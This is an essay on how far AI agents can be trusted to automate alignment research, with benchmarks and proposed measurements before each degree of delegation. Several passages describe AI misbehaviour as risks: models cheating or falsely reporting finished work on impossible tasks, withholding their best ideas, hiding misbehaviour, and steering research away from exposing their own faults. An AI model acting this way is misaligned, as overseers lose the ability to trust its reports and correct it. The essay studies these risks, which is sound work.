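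A missing idea is even harder to spot than a flawed one. If all forty proposals involve new training examples, the team may never consider that its existing training rewards false reports. A model with its own goals could also withhold its best ideas, and the team would not know even if it judged every proposal correctly. Some researchers could write their own proposals before reading the AI's, which would at least reveal obvious gaps.

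### AI selects and interprets

In this arrangement the agent also chooses which methods to test, reads the results and reports its findings. A person no longer has to choose each experiment before it can run, so a project that took weeks might take days.

People must be able to check whether the evidence supports the agent's conclusion. If the agent claims that a model's false reports fell from 12 to 1 percent on a set of tasks, someone can rerun the test. A claim that the model has become honest is much harder to check, because the model may behave differently in situations nobody tested.

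Bowkis and colleagues call a task "crisp" if it has clear criteria for success and "fuzzy" if it doesn't. People do some fuzzy tasks well, such as judging whether a photo contains a bus. Their judgment is systematically flawed on other fuzzy tasks, which often include deciding what a test result implies about a model's alignment.

Overclaiming is the most obvious source of error. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 percent of the time by default and GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had finished in 29 percent of samples. Models have less reason to cheat or overclaim on ordinary tasks, but a research question with no good answer may resemble an impossible task.

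Errors can also enter when an agent combines several sound results. Suppose ten studies look for a dangerous tendency in a model, and each has a 20 percent chance of missing it. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten million. But if all ten need the same assumption to work, and that assumption has a 5 percent chance of being false, the chance is at least 5 percent. Running a hundred more studies that need the same assumption wouldn't lower that minimum. Agents that share a model and its training data are especially likely to share assumptions, though human researchers do too.

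### AI sets the agenda

Finally, the agent might decide that false reports aren't the most important problem, choose another, and define a new measure of success. Bowkis and colleagues compare people's role at this stage to that of a funding body, which steers broadly and evaluates the results.

Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* describes full deference as letting AIs do virtually all the work of developing their successors, manage outside risks and make strategic decisions. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote it, expects that avoiding full deference will become increasingly uncompetitive as AI improves. He thinks it is safest to defer to AIs that are only slightly more capable than the minimum needed to automate safety work.

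At this stage people have to judge whether the agents are neglecting anything important, which they can't do by checking papers one at a time. Every paper could be correct even if none of them addressed the most serious danger. A flawed measure of success is more damaging here than a flawed experiment, because the flaw affects all later work that tries to score well on that measure.

A misaligned model with this much influence could steer effort away from research that would expose or correct its faults. If each generation of AI also helps judge whether the next is safe, the bias could persist after developers replace the original model.

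People can keep some oversight and still get most of the speed. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, distinguishes AI that matches the best human alignment researchers from a full "hand-off", in which people no longer play a meaningful part in keeping the work safe or good. AI could run the research while people evaluate it as it appears and step in only when they find a problem, but this depends on people being able to find the problems.

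### Would automating execution be enough?

Perhaps AI doesn't need to do more than carry out people's ideas. Wen and colleagues say that alignment has far more exciting directions than researchers to work on them, and Leike says that decisions based on taste take only a very small fraction of research time. Their remarks suggest an argument, although neither source takes it as far as the conclusion:

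1. There are more good research directions than people to pursue them.
2. Researchers spend most of their time on execution and little on judgment.
3. AI can take over the execution without making it worse.
4. The directions people already have, or will think of in the time they save, include the ones needed to make advanced AI safe.
5. So automating execution would speed up alignment research enough, even if AI never had a good idea.

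If judgment took 5 percent of the time, the bottleneck formula would allow research to go up to 20 times as fast. But the time a decision takes is a poor guide to its importance; the materials scientist, for example, may have picked her coating in ten minutes.

The main objection is to premise 4. A benchmark can measure whether a model makes fewer false reports, but the hardest questions in alignment can't be scored this way. One is whether safety tests on today's models will still be informative about models much smarter than the people testing them. A lab can't safely find out by releasing a possibly dangerous model and seeing what it does. Researchers have to decide what would count as evidence, and having agents run many experiments quickly doesn't settle that.

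Carlsmith and Leike both give the partial answer that people don't need to solve the whole problem themselves. They need to build an AI they can trust that is as good at alignment research as the best people, and it can then help with the rest. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that building it won't take major conceptual advances that experiments can't test.

Experiments can also improve how people check AI's work. Carlsmith suggests keeping recent results in string theory out of a model's training data. Physicists from other fields would then try to reproduce those results with the model's help, using various methods to check its claims. A method that worked might also help people check alignment research they couldn't evaluate alone.

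This makes premise 4 more plausible but doesn't establish it. Leike admits that Anthropic's researchers made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks despite working on them for much of 2025. Carlsmith accepts that someone would still have to combine different kinds of evidence to judge whether the AI researcher itself was safe.

The argument therefore gives good reason to automate execution now, but little reason to think that automating execution is enough. Wen and colleagues themselves want to hand well-specified problems to AI so that people can spend more time on vaguer and riskier ones. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) makes a similar case and adds that people will still have to decide which measures are worth improving.

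### Known failures and conceptual questions

Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number-go-up" research, they check whether a score improved. In "normal science", they also ask whether an experiment was sound and whether a hypothesis fits the data, and further experiments or mathematics can usually correct their mistakes. In "conceptual research", they have to evaluate the work mostly by thinking and arguing about it.

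The categories don't depend on how original the work is. Einstein's theory of relativity was a huge conceptual advance, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research because people could test its predictions. In alignment, conceptual research includes working out how an AI might become dangerous and planning for methods that nobody can test yet. Carlsmith thinks people have been much worse at judging this kind of work than work they can test, and points to the lasting disagreements in philosophy and politics.

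Fixing the ten known failures that Chen and colleagues studied is close to the number-go-up end, and comparatively safe to automate, because a benchmark measures whether a fix works and no one has to rely on a person's fallible judgment. This doesn't apply to failures that nobody has noticed, because they have no benchmarks.

*Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) draws a further distinction between research, whether empirical or conceptual, and direct work on making a particular AI system more aligned. One reason is that subtle misalignment in the AI doing the work could cause different amounts of damage in each. People can catch a biased experiment before they act on it, but biased training data may change the next model's behaviour before anyone notices.

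Researchers have started to measure conceptual ability directly. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, combine three benchmarks from Redwood Research:

- LMCA, which makes up 60 percent of the index, tests how well models judge arguments about philosophy, decision theory and AI risk. It has 560 short texts that each take a position, 1,461 arguments against them and 2,140 expert ratings.
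- ACCoRD (20 percent) tests whether a model's answers are consistent. A model shouldn't say, for example, that two things are more likely to be true together than one of them is on its own. The index uses 567 checks that the researchers approved by hand.
- DTBench (20 percent) has 407 multiple-choice questions about decisions that involve copies or accurate predictions of the model itself.

LMCA's experts rate arguments rather than conclusions because people who disagree about the answer can often agree that an argument is weak. According to Epoch AI, the experts rate arguments on seven scales, including strength, correctness and an overall rating. A model's score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts', multiplied by 100.

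Because the experts don't agree perfectly, Cooper and colleagues estimate that an ideal model would score about 85 on LMCA. It would score about 100 on the other two benchmarks, so the ceiling for the whole index is about 91 (0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100). In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6 ± 2.1. Claude Fable 5 answered 98 percent of the DTBench questions correctly, so most of the room for improvement is in LMCA and the third benchmark. Scores have risen roughly linearly since late 2024, and the researchers loosely expect models to approach the LMCA ceiling around August 2027.

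This progress is encouraging, but the index measures only part of conceptual research. Emery Cooper rated nearly all of the LMCA arguments, so a model scores high mostly by agreeing with one researcher's judgment. Other experts agreed with each other fairly well on the arguments they rated independently, which suggests that the ratings aren't just personal taste. But a model can also be consistent and wrong, and the index doesn't yet test whether models can come up with good arguments of their own.

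Skill at judging arguments may not carry over to choosing research either. Opus 5 leads this index but scored near chance on the small set of safety proposals that Baig and colleagues used.

### Would capabilities research speed up more?

The same agents can do capabilities research, which aims to make models more powerful. If automation speeds up capabilities research more than safety research, people could have less time to find problems before the next model arrives.

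Capabilities researchers can usually train a model, run a benchmark and see whether a change helped. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) notes that safety is harder to measure, partly because a model might hide its misbehaviour. Mistakes in capabilities research also do less harm. A failed training run wastes money, but the lab can try again, whereas a mistaken safety judgment could lead it to release a dangerous model.

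A reader commenting on Carlsmith's essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research*, argues that the difference may be impossible to remove. Companies can ultimately judge capabilities by objective measures like revenue, but have to rely on human judgment for alignment. Companies also have stronger incentives to automate capabilities work, and frmsaul points out that some data companies already sell tasks for training AI to do it.

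Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that AI might accelerate AI research without mastering the open-ended skills that their agents lacked. If so, poor judgment about open questions would hold back safety research more than capabilities research.

Carlsmith observes that alignment experiments often need much less computing power than capabilities experiments. AI agents supply labour, so they should help most where labour is the main constraint. Suppose training runs take half the time in a capabilities project but a fifth in a safety project. If agents did everything else instantly, the capabilities project would go twice as fast and the safety project five times as fast. Carlsmith warns that this advantage could disappear if making models safe requires experiments with the earliest and most expensive stage of training.

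Capabilities researchers also have to deal with agents that cheat or tell people what they want to hear, so companies have commercial reasons to fix these problems. And researchers can make more of safety measurable. Leike says they have done this by having AI agents test other models for bad behaviour.

Safety research could gain at least as much as capabilities research on known failures with good benchmarks, but capabilities research probably has the advantage on conceptual questions. Even equal gains would create a problem if people still had to answer the conceptual questions. If new generations of models arrived five times as fast, a team that used to have ten months to assess each one would have two. Cooper and colleagues hope to improve models' conceptual reasoning in particular, so that AI can help with this work before it becomes dangerous in other ways.

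### What to measure before delegating more

Each degree of delegation needs evidence about the work that people would stop doing themselves:

| What AI would take over | What to measure first |
|---|---|
| Execution | How often agents run the experiment people specified, and how many deliberate errors reviewers catch |
| Proposing ideas | How AI ideas that people selected turn out, compared with people's own ideas and with the same executor |
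| Selection and interpretation | How often agents choose useful experiments and reach sound conclusions, compared with researchers who have the same information and budget |
| Setting the agenda | Whether AI can identify questions that later proved important, along with separate evidence about its motives |

Replication benchmarks like *PaperBench* measure how well agents execute research, but not how well people check the agents' work. Bowkis and colleagues propose an experiment in which one team has an agent insert errors into research papers and another team looks for them with AI's help. If the reviewers miss many serious errors, the lab should improve its reviewing before it increases the number of experiments.

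The Stanford design would work for safety ideas proposed by a current model, as long as the executors also carried out some of the ideas that people rejected.

To measure selection and interpretation, Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving agents the notes, code and intermediate results of completed projects and comparing how well agents and people continue the work. The projects have to be ones the model couldn't have seen in training. Some should have no clear answer, so that an agent gets credit for saying the evidence is insufficient.

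An agenda is the hardest contribution to test, because its value may take years to become clear. In *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do*, Clymer suggests leaving everything after 2020 out of a model's training data and checking whether the model makes superhuman forecasts and discovers key results in major fields. Success would be impressive, but most of those results would come from fields where experiments could correct a mistake.

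Such a test would also show only what the model can do, and a misaligned model might use the same ability for other purposes. Carlsmith would therefore study how a model's behaviour carries over from work people can check to work they can't, and use tools to examine its internal reasoning and motives. A lab would need strong evidence of both kinds before it let AI decide what to study in alignment research.
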